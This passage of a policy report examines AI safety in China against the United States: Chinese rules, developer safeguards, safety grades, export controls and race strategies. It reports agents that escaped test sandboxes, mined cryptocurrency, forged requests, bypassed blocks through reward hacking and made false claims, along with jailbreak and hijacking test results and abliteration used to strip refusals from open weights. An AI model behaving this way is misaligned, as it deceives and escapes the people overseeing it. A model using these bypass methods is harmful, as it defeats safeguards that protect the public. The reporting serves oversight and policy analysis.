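Chinese officials know about the other risks. The 2024 standard told companies to watch for AI that deceives people or copies itself, and for the use of AI to make biological weapons, but did not include these among the 31 risks they had to test for. The Governance Framework 3.0, released in September 2026 under the Cyberspace Administration's guidance, is more specific, describing agents that acquire resources on their own, hide their abilities from evaluators and exploit weaknesses in isolated test systems. Wang Lihong, a deputy director of a bureau at the Administration,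 said the same month that recent escapes from test environments showed "extreme loss-of-control risks".

The largest gap in China's rules is before launch. The 2023 measures exempt organisations that develop AI without offering it to the public, so a laboratory could run powerful agents internally for months before those rules applied. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face at this stage, during an internal evaluation. American federal law is no stricter about internal use, but California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of the catastrophic risks it poses.

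China also lacks a public body that tests AI models as Britain's AISI does. It set up a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in February 2025, but Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, found that it mainly represented China abroad and did not appear equipped to test frontier models itself. In early November 2026, China's top economic planning agency said it was speeding up new safety standards for developers.

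### New safeguards at Alibaba, Tencent, Moonshot and Z.ai

Chinese developers began to announce safeguards against dangerous capabilities in the second half of 2026. Alibaba says it sorted Qwen4-Max's training data by the intent of each task, keeping material about finding and fixing vulnerabilities and removing material about attacking (Singh, 2026, *Alibaba says Qwen4-Max cuts task costs by 60%, boosts cyber safeguards*). When it trained the model to write software, the company says, it checked whether the code worked and whether it had security flaws. It says it also used dedicated safety data and post-training to protect against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse.

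The evidence that these measures work comes from Alibaba itself. ABC Color's *Alibaba presenta su nuevo modelo de IA, Qwen4-Max* (2026) reports that the company's experts concluded Qwen4-Max had become much better at cyber defence and safer against offensive use. *Alibaba phát hành rộng rãi mô hình AI Qwen4-Max*, a Vietnamese report, says that internal evaluations found no sign that the model would significantly help users carry out dangerous tasks.

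Moonshot said in October that it had deliberately weakened Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and Tencent said in November that it had limited its Hy4 model's cyber training to defensive purposes. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, expects models' cyber abilities, and later their biological abilities, to reach a point "where it's actually possible to do harm" (Ding and Anderson, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*).

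Z.ai acted earlier. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that in August the company held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at exploiting security flaws. It used the time for security reviews and warned organisations about flaws in their systems. It also trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, told Baptista and Chen that this was, to his knowledge, the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly delayed open weights for safety reasons.

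There is good evidence for filtering training data in at least one field. Researchers at Oxford, the nonprofit EleutherAI and AISI removed the roughly 8–9% of training data related to biological threats and trained models from scratch on the rest. Homeland Security News Wire's *Filtered Data Stops Openly Available AI Models from Performing Dangerous Tasks* reports that these models did as well as unfiltered ones on standard tests and resisted attempts to teach them the missing knowledge with up to 25,000 papers.

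Cyber skills are probably harder to filter out, because fixing a flaw and exploiting it both require finding it first. A model may also pick up these skills indirectly through distillation, as Anthropic found. Xiaojian Li, founder of the Chinese safety company Fangcun AI, called filtering a good balance of cost and effectiveness but "not perfect".

### What Chinese developers publish

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) allows a direct comparison with American companies. Seven outside experts, including Zeng Yi, a prominent safety researcher in Beijing, graded nine developers on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. These are the grades for the American and Chinese companies:

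| Company | Overall grade (score out of 4.3) | Current harms | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B− | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D− | D+ | C− |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | C− | F | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | C− | F | D− |
| xAI | F (0.65) | F | D− | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D− | F | F |

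The top four companies are American, but Elon Musk's xAI scored below two Chinese ones. Alibaba and Z.ai also outscored Meta on current harms, a category that includes performance on safety benchmarks and user privacy. They did worst on risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous capabilities. This is roughly what one would expect from companies that follow Chinese law and do little beyond it, and the reviewers made the same point about their safety frameworks.

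A safety framework is a company's published plan for recognising dangerous capabilities and responding to them. None of the three Chinese companies had published one, though Z.ai had promised to at the 2024 Seoul summit. A domestic template had been available since July 2025, when Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, and Concordia AI published a framework with "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that no model should cross. It covers risks including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

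The grades measure disclosure as much as conduct. A company that tests carefully but publishes nothing will score badly. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer the institute's survey. The institute's campaign against superintelligence probably also affects what it chooses to measure. The evidence predates the safeguards announced from August onwards.

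SemiAnalysis found a similar pattern. Leading Chinese developers had published safety test results for 3.6% of 857 models, or about 31, according to the Vietnamese report. The figure comes without an American equivalent, and a count of every release probably includes many small variants that would not merit a separate report. American laboratories usually publish a system card, a document on a model's tests and safeguards, with each major release.

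### Tests by American and British institutes

CAISI ran its first large test of Chinese models in 2025, comparing three DeepSeek models with four American ones. It ran the downloaded weights itself. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study* reports that when CAISI used publicly known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), the DeepSeek models gave detailed help with phishing, malware and similar requests 95–100% of the time, compared with 5–12% for the American models.

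CAISI also tested hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email. Cybernews' *DeepSeek popularity raises concerns* reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as the leading American agents to follow the hidden instructions.

The results for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in July 2026 were more mixed. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But when working as an agent, it refused none of ten tasks that involved turning a software flaw into an attack. It seems to have recognised malicious requests more readily when the wording was openly malicious. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did, though fewer than other Chinese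 models. None of 31 public hijacking attacks succeeded against it.

Later tests also found weak refusals of cyber tasks. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations when CAISI and AISI tested it together in July, according to NIST. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but the testers got past this by asking again. The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on a series of simulated attacks after Z.ai's two-week delay, and the model refused none of them, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

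One objection to these results is that CAISI, one of the testers, belongs to a rival government. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the 2025 results as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and proof that American AI dominates. The July 2026 comparison was also uneven. CAISI tested the American models with the filters their companies run around them, but ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any filters Z.ai may apply. The test is therefore a poor comparison of the companies' products, though it fairly compares what an attacker can get, because anyone can download GLM-5.2 without the filters.

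The objection is not enough to dismiss the results. CAISI reported findings that favoured GLM-5.2, and a British institute took part in the Kimi test. Sceptics can also download the same weights and repeat much of the work. Researchers at the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, ran similar tests on chatbots in late 2025. They report in Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-Max gave them instructions for making drugs, poisons and explosives after a simple trick that OpenAI had blocked long before. They also note that DeepSeek's own papers reported a jailbreak rate up to three times that of comparable models.

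### Incidents with Chinese agents

The best-known Chinese incident involves ROME, an experimental agent linked to Alibaba. Its developers reported that during training, without being told to, it opened a connection from an Alibaba Cloud computer to an outside machine and diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. Alibaba's security systems detected and stopped the activity, and there was no evidence that the agent had spread.

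DeepSeek disclosed in September 2026 that agents in its training system had looked for answers through channels they were not meant to use and had tried to forge users' requests. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian think tank ASPI, writes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that they also reached the software site GitHub despite a block and brought down some internal systems. He read the technical papers that Chinese laboratories published in 2026 and found similar, milder behaviour at Xiaomi and Z.ai. He attributes it to reward hacking, in which an agent finds an unintended way to score well instead of doing the task. American agents do this too, and OpenAI considers it a main cause of the attack on Hugging Face.

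Two incidents involving Chinese models attracted more alarm than they deserved. The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026), citing the American company Frontier Security, reported that Kimi K3 got out of a British government test environment in August. The environment had been misconfigured and already allowed access to some websites. In October, the Canadian developer Cohere said that one of Alibaba's small Qwen models had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing. The file held only placeholder text, and the test environment blocked the transfer. The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server* reports that outside researchers suspected the model had picked up the behaviour while being trained on Alibaba's own cloud. Cohere may also compete with Alibaba for customers.

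Experiments show that Chinese and American models misbehave in similar ways. In one simulated contest for business contracts, agents running on Alibaba's and Moonshot's models each made at least one false claim in 88% of sessions, and those on DeepSeek's in 84%. American models did so at about the same rate. The experiment was one of at least 20 studies and evaluations that Reuters collected from more than 200 documents. Reuters found no case of a Chinese agent independently escaping to the wider internet.

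This could mean that Chinese agents are not yet capable enough, as Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, suggested. It could also mean that nobody has told the public. Chinese rules from 2025 require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, but not to publish them. American federal law doesn't generally require publication either, but the public first heard of the OpenAI attack from its victim, Hugging Face. Colville considers disclosure by victims less reliable in China. Z.ai has taken down its public list of vulnerabilities found by GLM-5.3 and says it will publish future findings through state databases.

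### Why safeguards come off open weights

A company that runs its own model can screen each request before it reaches the model, check each answer before it reaches the user, and ban people who keep asking for help with crimes. These protections run outside the model, on the company's servers, so someone who downloads the weights doesn't get them. Two of the protections that Z.ai added to GLM-5.3, the screening of requests and the monitoring of the model's work, are of this kind.

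Refusals remain because they are trained into the model, but a user can train them away. A quicker method, called abliteration, finds the pattern of internal activity that accompanies a refusal and edits the weights to suppress it. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that Anthropic did this to GLM-5.3 and found that the altered model still performed most normal tasks. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but the method is well known and others can check the result. Filtering the training data offers better protection, because removing refusals cannot expose knowledge the model never learned.

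The security company CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had used a Chinese open model from DeepSeek in attacks on organisations in 14 countries. Defenders use Chinese open models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to repair its security after the July attack, according to ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident*.

Open weights are hard to protect, which gives developers a reason to keep their best models closed. China's Commerce Ministry gave them another in October 2026, when it proposed banning the export of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. Large language models that it deems "world-leading" could also face limits on use abroad. Publishing a model's weights exports them everywhere and cannot be undone, but a company that keeps them private can still comply with whatever the ministry decides. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max the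 following month.

The timing suggests a possible connection, but Alibaba also kept Qwen3-Max closed in 2025, before the proposal and before Chinese models had such strong cyber skills. Commercial reasons could explain both decisions.

### Rivalry and domestic politics

Domestic politics explains most of China's binding AI rules. The government already censors newspapers and websites, and would have wanted to control chatbots even without competition from American companies. Concern about lonely users of companion apps also has little to do with the United States.

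The rivalry matters more for the newer measures on cyber capability. Charles Li, an analyst at the security organisation TeamT5, thinks Beijing wants tighter export controls because it increasingly regards these capabilities as strategic assets. The US Commerce Department also used export controls in June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of the model's release, as the Future of Life Institute recounts. But export policy can't fully explain the Chinese measures, because Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 two months before the Chinese proposal. Z.ai had seen Anthropic restrict Mythos and OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, and it may well have concluded that a similar scandal would ruin its business abroad. If so, American developers' behaviour made a Chinese competitor more careful.

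The rivalry discourages caution about the pace of development. After American executives called for a slowdown in September, Chinese researchers and state media replied that slowing down could preserve the American lead. Chinese companies, unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, have not faced public demands from their own staff to slow down.

Some people in China argue for restraint. On 30 September, Zeng Yi wrote in *Study Times*, the Central Party School's newspaper for Communist Party officials, that superintelligence must not be developed or deployed until its developers can guarantee control over it. He compared the possible disaster to Chernobyl and warned against putting competition before governance. But Tang Jie of Z.ai has named superintelligence and self-improving AI as his company's goals. The proposed export ban would not settle this disagreement, because it would restrict who can use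 a powerful Chinese model but leave laboratories free to build more powerful ones at home.

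## Influence over other countries' AI

China's proposed export ban would let Beijing decide who abroad may use the country's best models. In June 2026, Washington decided who abroad could use two American models. A country can also influence AI elsewhere by supplying computing power, by setting rules that others follow, and through the political views in its models' answers. Some of these influences are much harder to escape than others.

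| Channel | What the supplier provides | What the user depends on | How the user could leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed models | Access over the internet | The supplier's permission, prices and updates | Switch to another service and retest everything built on the old one |
| Open-weight models | Files to download | New versions, and tools made for that model | Keep the old version, or repeat the adaptation on another model |
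| Computing power | Chips, cloud services, data centres | Licences, spare parts and matching software | Find another supplier and rebuild, which can take years |
| Rules | Standards, licence conditions, membership of governance bodies | The market or hardware that comes with compliance | Change the rules at home and risk losing that access |
| Political views | Answers to users' questions | Facts and framing that users may not notice | Test the model, retrain it or replace it |

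A company can often switch its software to a different AI model within weeks, because most models accept text and return text. Switching chip suppliers takes longer, because an operator that has equipped a data centre with Nvidia servers has also bought cooling, networking and software to suit them. The operator owns its chips, though, so they keep running if the US government refuses to license further exports. A company that rents the same chips from an American cloud provider can lose access immediately, even if the data centre is in its own city.

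### What the adoption figures count

Alibaba said in August 2026 that its Qwen models had passed 3 billion downloads, according to Fortune's *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (2026). The Free Press Journal's *Alibaba’s Qwen AI Models Cross 3 Billion Downloads* gives the period as six months, but *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), from the Chinese trade promotion body CCPIT, describes a cumulative total across all platforms. Hugging Face counted 2.045 billion Qwen downloads on its own site in 2026, more than three times the combined total for Google's models (418 million) and Meta's (227 million).

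Hugging Face's download figures count requests for a model's files, not deployments. Lambert and Brand (2026) point out in *The ATOM Report* that software can make these requests automatically. A startup whose test system fetches a model every night adds 365 downloads a year, while a bank that downloads the model once and uses it to serve a million customers adds one.

Very small models, those with under a billion parameters, account for 83% of all downloads in Hugging Face's history, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026). Even among the roughly 1,500 prominent language models that Lambert and Brand studied, about three-quarters of downloads were of models with under 10 billion parameters. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models were downloaded about as many times as all models from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Models of this size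 are useful for sorting emails or running on a phone, but they are not the frontier agents that worry governments.

American models do better among large models than they do in total downloads. Lambert and Brand compare each model's downloads with a target for its size class. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super reached 17 to 20 times their targets, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Z.ai's GLM-4.7 fell well short of theirs.

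Another measure is the number of derivatives, which are models that people make by altering existing ones. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face counts of 151,448 derivatives for Qwen and 82,506 for Google's models. Alibaba claims more than 300,000 for Qwen. An earlier Hugging Face breakdown shows that Qwen's lead came from adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that adjust a model without changing the original. Qwen had about 94,000 adapters and Google 39,000, but Google had slightly more fine-tuned models (32,433 against 28,908). An adapter works only with the model it was made for, so a developer who leaves Qwen has to train a new one, though this may not cost much if the developer has kept the training data.

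China's share of open-model use depends on which models a researcher includes. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analyzes Hugging Face's download history up to August 2025, and The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* reports the paper's national shares. Lambert and Brand also use data from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to models from many companies.

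| Measure | Chinese models | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads of prominent language models up to March 2026 (Lambert and Brand) | 1.15 billion (56%) | 723 million (35%) |
| Downloads of popular new models (Longpre and colleagues) | 44% | 28% |
| New derivatives of prominent models, February 2026 (Lambert and Brand) | 70% | about 26% |
| Text processed by the ten most-used open models on OpenRouter, January 2026 (Lambert and Brand) | 73% | at most 27% |

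The countries in the table are where the developers are headquartered, so the figures do not show where the users are. They also leave out closed models. The investor Tunguz notes that open models still do only a fraction of the work AI models perform. Anthropic said in June that one of its closed models, Claude Fable 5, was "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", though it did not say how many used it.

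Some well-known organisations have built on Chinese models. Hugging Face (2026) names Airbnb as a user of open models, and Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company's customer service agent relied heavily on Qwen. AI Singapore, a national research programme, built a 2025 version of its Southeast Asian language model, SEA-LION, on Qwen after using Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma for earlier versions. Asian companies also buy American models. Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian company, is giving Claude to 50,000 employees in 56 countries, according to Anthropic.

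### American packages and Chinese parts

The American AI Exports Program aims to sell complete AI systems to foreign buyers. Trump ordered it in July 2025, and the Commerce Department invited proposals from groups of companies between April and June 2026. Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program* lists the five layers a standing group must offer: chips and other hardware, data systems, models, security, and applications for a field such as health or education. A health ministry could buy a data centre, a model and a program that reads X-rays from one group of suppliers.

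The U.S. Department of Commerce presumes that a package has enough American content if at least 51% of the hardware, by value, comes from the United States. Foreign companies may join a group unless they are in China or under Chinese ownership or control. Each proposal must name a target market and the foreign competition there. Approved groups may get faster export licence reviews, introductions to foreign governments and referrals to federal lenders. Companies may also form a group for a single deal, in which case they need to supply only the layers the buyer wants, according to the department's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026).

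Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, worry that the AI exports programme will approve deals that companies would have pursued anyway. They want the government to use it as a tool of economic statecraft. In November the administration planned to name more than two dozen companies, including Nvidia and possibly Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in EconoTimes' *Trump Administration Plans to Name Nvidia* (2026). These companies already sell widely abroad, so the criticism has some force. The programme would make more difference in countries where a loan or a quicker licence decided whether a project went ahead.

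Chinese companies mostly offer the parts of an AI system separately. A developer can download a small Qwen model for free, pay a low price for a larger one, or rent servers from Alibaba, whose cloud business sells Qwen to companies in Southeast Asia and Africa. A university with one server can download a model and start using it the same day, without an export licence or negotiations between governments.

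The Chinese offer is weakest in hardware, because of the chip shortage and the November rule. Customers can avoid this problem by running Qwen on another company's computers. If that company is American, it is paid for the computing and Alibaba may earn nothing. Alibaba plans to charge the heaviest users of its open models, according to *Qwen обошла модели Meta и Google по загрузкам* (2026), a Russian report. The charges would bring in money but make the models less attractive to the businesses that depend on them most.

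A government that can borrow and wants a working hospital system soon has reason to prefer the American package. Software developers who want to choose their own components will often do better with a Chinese model. The two strategies therefore compete less directly than they appear to from total sales or downloads, and a country may well buy American data centres and run Qwen, a Chinese model, in them.

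### Rules that travel with chips and membership

China has tried to gain influence over AI governance by founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the organization, with its headquarters in the city. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) names Russia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Laos and Indonesia among the founders, and Forum Macao's *Brazil and China among founding members of international organisation for AI co-operation* (2026) adds Brazil. The members also include ten African countries, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*.

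The organisation's stated aims are international cooperation, joint research and AI that is safe and fair. InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026) reports that the day after the signing, Xi offered developing countries 5,000 places in AI training courses and seminars. The courses may matter sooner than the organisation does. The announcement did not specify which products they would use, but an engineer who learned on Qwen and Alibaba's cloud would have a reason to choose them again at work.

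The United States belongs to a rival body, the Global Partnership on AI, which joined forces with the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in 2024. All existing members must agree before a new one can join. According to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*, the Global Partnership's members include Brazil and Serbia, which also helped found the Shanghai organisation. Membership therefore isn't a reliable sign that a country has chosen a side.

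American licence conditions have affected other countries' rules more directly than declarations from Shanghai or the OECD. In July 2025 Malaysia began to require permits for American AI chips leaving or passing through the country. The Decoder's *Malaysia tightens grip on US AI chip shipments* described this as making Malaysia an extension of American export controls. Under the November 2026 rule, BIS considers a country's own export controls and its cooperation with Washington in licence decisions. Diario de Pernambuco's *EUA restringem exportação de chips de IA para o Brasil* (2026) adds that a country that tolerates evasion could get a lower rating in the American control system. A government that ignores BIS might leave its data centres without chips, while ignoring the declarations has little consequence.

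Technical standards can have a similar effect. If a country's hospitals may buy only AI systems that pass a certain security test, suppliers whose products already pass have an advantage, and changing the test later means retesting every system in use. This is one reason the American programme includes standards in its packages.

### Political views in models' answers

Chinese law requires a chatbot to pass content tests before its public launch in mainland China, which gives developers a reason to shape what their models say about politics. The law does not require the same behaviour abroad, but a model trained for both markets may behave that way there too.

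In its 2025 tests of DeepSeek, CAISI asked politically sensitive questions and checked the answers for claims it classed as inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many of these claims as the American models did. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking later that year, it found heavy censorship in Chinese but much less in English. Results in one language are therefore a poor guide to a model's answers in another.

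These results are good evidence that the models differ on subjects the Chinese government cares about. They don't show that American models are neutral, because an American agency chose which narratives to look for and chose only Chinese ones. The US government also has views about what models should say. In July 2025 Trump told federal agencies to buy only language models that were "ideologically neutral", and cited ideas about diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of what to avoid. A fair comparison would include questions that are awkward for each government, and graders from countries allied with neither.

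Political slant can also spread to models built on other models. A Thai company might use Qwen to build a tutor for schoolchildren, train it on mathematics and never ask it about Taiwan. Pupils who did ask would probably get an answer close to Qwen's original one, without knowing whose model it was. A developer with the weights can train away a refusal, but a misleading account is harder to correct because someone has to notice it first and supply a better one. Users of a closed model can't alter the weights themselves, so they have to use instructions and filters or switch suppliers.

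### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had been on sale for only a few days. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, and was available to fewer customers.

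Anthropic turned off both models for everyone, including Americans, because the order took effect immediately and the company could not reliably separate foreign users from American ones, according to The Free Press Journal. Older Claude models stayed available. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

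The letter gave no details of the security concern. According to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic said the method was to ask the model to read a particular program's code and fix its flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models but wanted the law to set out a transparent process.

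Anthropic had been in a dispute with the administration before the order. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reports that the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and that the government had put it on a supply chain blacklist. A Pentagon official publicly supported putting national security first. There is no proof that the dispute led to the order, but customers abroad could not rule it out.

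The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", though no federal law required such approval.

Businesses had to respond to the order before they knew how long it would last. The National Law Review advised companies to find every internal tool, customer service system and agent that called either model, and disable or redirect it. The risk was greatest for software that automatically used the newest Claude model, since it might be sending requests abroad or on behalf of foreign employees without anyone noticing.

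Foreign users lost access even if their country was a US ally. Britain's AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards before its release, yet British customers were cut off along with everyone else. European officials had told Edelman they feared this kind of cut-off. Foreign governments had no obvious way to appeal, because the order was addressed to an American company.

The order did limited harm because it did not last long and customers could fall back on Claude Opus 4.8. A longer order covering every American frontier model would have been much worse. The sensible precaution against that is to have a second supplier or keep an open model ready. An open model about half a year behind the frontier would be a poor substitute in some research and cyber defence, but good enough for many customer service systems.

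Neither government can recall weights that people have already downloaded. A company that downloaded Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to its own servers could keep using it whatever Washington, Beijing or Z.ai decided. But the copy would not improve, and the company would have to find and fix problems without Z.ai's help.

Alibaba's closed Qwen4-Max gives foreign customers no such protection. Alibaba could withdraw the model, and Beijing could order the company to do so under the export limits the Commerce Ministry proposed in October. Moving from Fable to Qwen4-Max to escape American politics would therefore expose a company to Chinese politics. The Russian report on Qwen's downloads treats possible limits on foreign access as a risk to Alibaba too, since foreign developers account for much of Qwen's reach.

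### Malaysia, Singapore and Brazil

The November rule requires licences for advanced chips in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. These countries have about 5.5 gigawatts of data centres, or 7–9% of the world's operating capacity, according to DBS figures in The Business Times' *‘Chilling effect’*. The rule exempts American-owned companies, which makes American cloud providers more attractive there. "Two companies in the same building in Singapore could face quite different rules," the economist Ramkishen Rajan said in The Business Times' *US chip curbs could give American data centre operators an edge*.

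This especially affects projects meant to reduce dependence on foreign companies. Matthias Hendrichs, an adviser to AI companies, says in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* that the rule hits telecoms companies, research institutes and national AI projects that want to own their chips. Those that rent from an American cloud provider are less affected. The rule therefore steers countries towards renting computing power from American companies, which Washington can cut off most easily.

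Malaysia has the most to lose in Southeast Asia, according to CIMB, a Malaysian bank. The government approved 123.5 billion ringgit of data centre and cloud projects in the first nine months of 2026, more than a third of all approved investment. The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* reports that CIMB's worst case, six months of disruption and delays to a quarter of the capacity under construction, would lower economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points. That is a small reduction for an economy that grew by 5.5% in the third quarter. Investors were more alarmed at first. Latiff and Kok's *US AI chip curbs threaten Southeast Asia data centre boom, shares slump* reports that shares in two Malaysian data centre suppliers fell by nearly 20% the day after the announcement.

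"We will comply", said Malaysia's second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, who expected talks with Washington to find common ground. Malaysia can offer the electricity it has secured for a planned 12.3 gigawatts of data centres. Kenanga, another Malaysian bank, thinks American cloud companies that face restrictions on building at home could move projects to Malaysia, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants*. That could sustain the country's construction boom but would leave it with less control over who runs the data centres.

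Singapore is offering transparency in return for access to US AI chips. HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia* gives 2025 figures showing that Nvidia attributed 22% of its global chip revenue to Singapore, but only 1% of the chips were used there. Most go straight to other countries. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said the government knew how the chips in Singapore's data centres were being used and could help American authorities check. In return, Singapore wants "trusted access" for its companies, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*. This is a sensible approach for a small country with effective customs officers, since Washington's stated complaint is that chips go missing.

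Brazil has been less accommodating. Its government set up a task force to study the rule and is considering whether to contest it. Exame's *Por que o Brasil entrou na lista dos EUA* (2026) reports that ABES, an association of about 2,000 Brazilian software and technology companies, says the exemption could give American subsidiaries an unfair advantage over local businesses. But people close to the government told Folha de Pernambuco (*Governo Lula avalia contestar restrições dos EUA à venda de chips*) that the United States has broad control over the supply of these chips, and that the rule had caused little concern in the executive branch.

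Brazil could bargain with its minerals, which it has already offered in exchange for chips, according to The Rio Times' *US Rule Targets AI Chip Shipments to Brazil* (2026). There is some precedent for trading other help for computing power. Washington relaxed its chip curbs on the United Arab Emirates in 2026 after the country's support in the Iran conflict, according to a headline in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. Brazil's membership of the Shanghai organisation might help it get Chinese training and technology, but probably not many advanced chips, because Huawei has few to spare.

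A country can build a national model on a modest scale. Singtel, Singapore's largest telecoms company, runs a national AI service with a planned capacity of 6 megawatts, of which 4 are installed. A 6-megawatt site could run 3,000 Nvidia B200s, assuming each uses 2 kilowatts including cooling. At 40% of their peak speed at 16-bit precision, the chips could complete a training run the size of Kimi K2.5's in about 25 days, and one of GPT-5's estimated size in a little over nine months. These estimates leave out failed runs and experiments. The country would also need researchers and data, which may be harder to get than the chips.

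Most countries would get more from adapting an existing open model to their languages and running it on computers they control than from training a frontier model. They would still need chips, but far fewer, and they would not have to settle on one country's models. AI Singapore has used both American and Chinese models as the base for SEA-LION. A national programme that keeps its own training data and tests can switch to a better or safer base model when one appears.

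## Arguments for winning, deterring and slowing the race

Most countries must accept whatever the United States and China decide about how fast to build more capable AI. Strategists, philosophers and officials give the two governments conflicting advice, but they share more assumptions than their conclusions suggest.

| Question | Win the race | Refuse to race | Threaten sabotage | Deny that it is a race |
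|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could the first country with superintelligence dominate the rest? | Yes | Perhaps, but less easily than people think | Yes, so its rivals will try to stop it | Only by crippling or subduing its rival |
| Will the rival race anyway? | Assume so | Less likely if the other side holds back | Not if it expects sabotage | More likely if everyone keeps calling it a race |
| How can people keep control of AI? | Get far ahead, then slow down | Slow down and cooperate | Stop any one state from rushing ahead | Test and regulate it like other dangerous technology |

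### The case for an American lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, the former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this case in June 2024, in Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail*. It has four premises:

1. Superintelligence may arrive within years, and the first country to have it would gain a decisive military advantage.
2. China will try to build it and could succeed.
3. A dictatorship with that much power could make its rule permanent and impose its will abroad, so democracies should get there first.
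4. Making superintelligence safe takes time, which only a country with a comfortable lead can afford.

He concludes that the United States must build and protect a lead, then use it to set safety rules for everyone else.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this a decisive strategic advantage. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* quotes his definition, a level of advantage sufficient for its holder "to achieve complete world domination". Aschenbrenner's main example is the 1991 Gulf War, when an American-led coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people, and Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000.

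The comparison depends on how much AI speeds up research. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten years of progress per year, a two-year lead would equal the 20-year gap in the Gulf War, and the current American lead of about six months would equal five years. Without that acceleration, a two-year lead in AI would give a much smaller military advantage.

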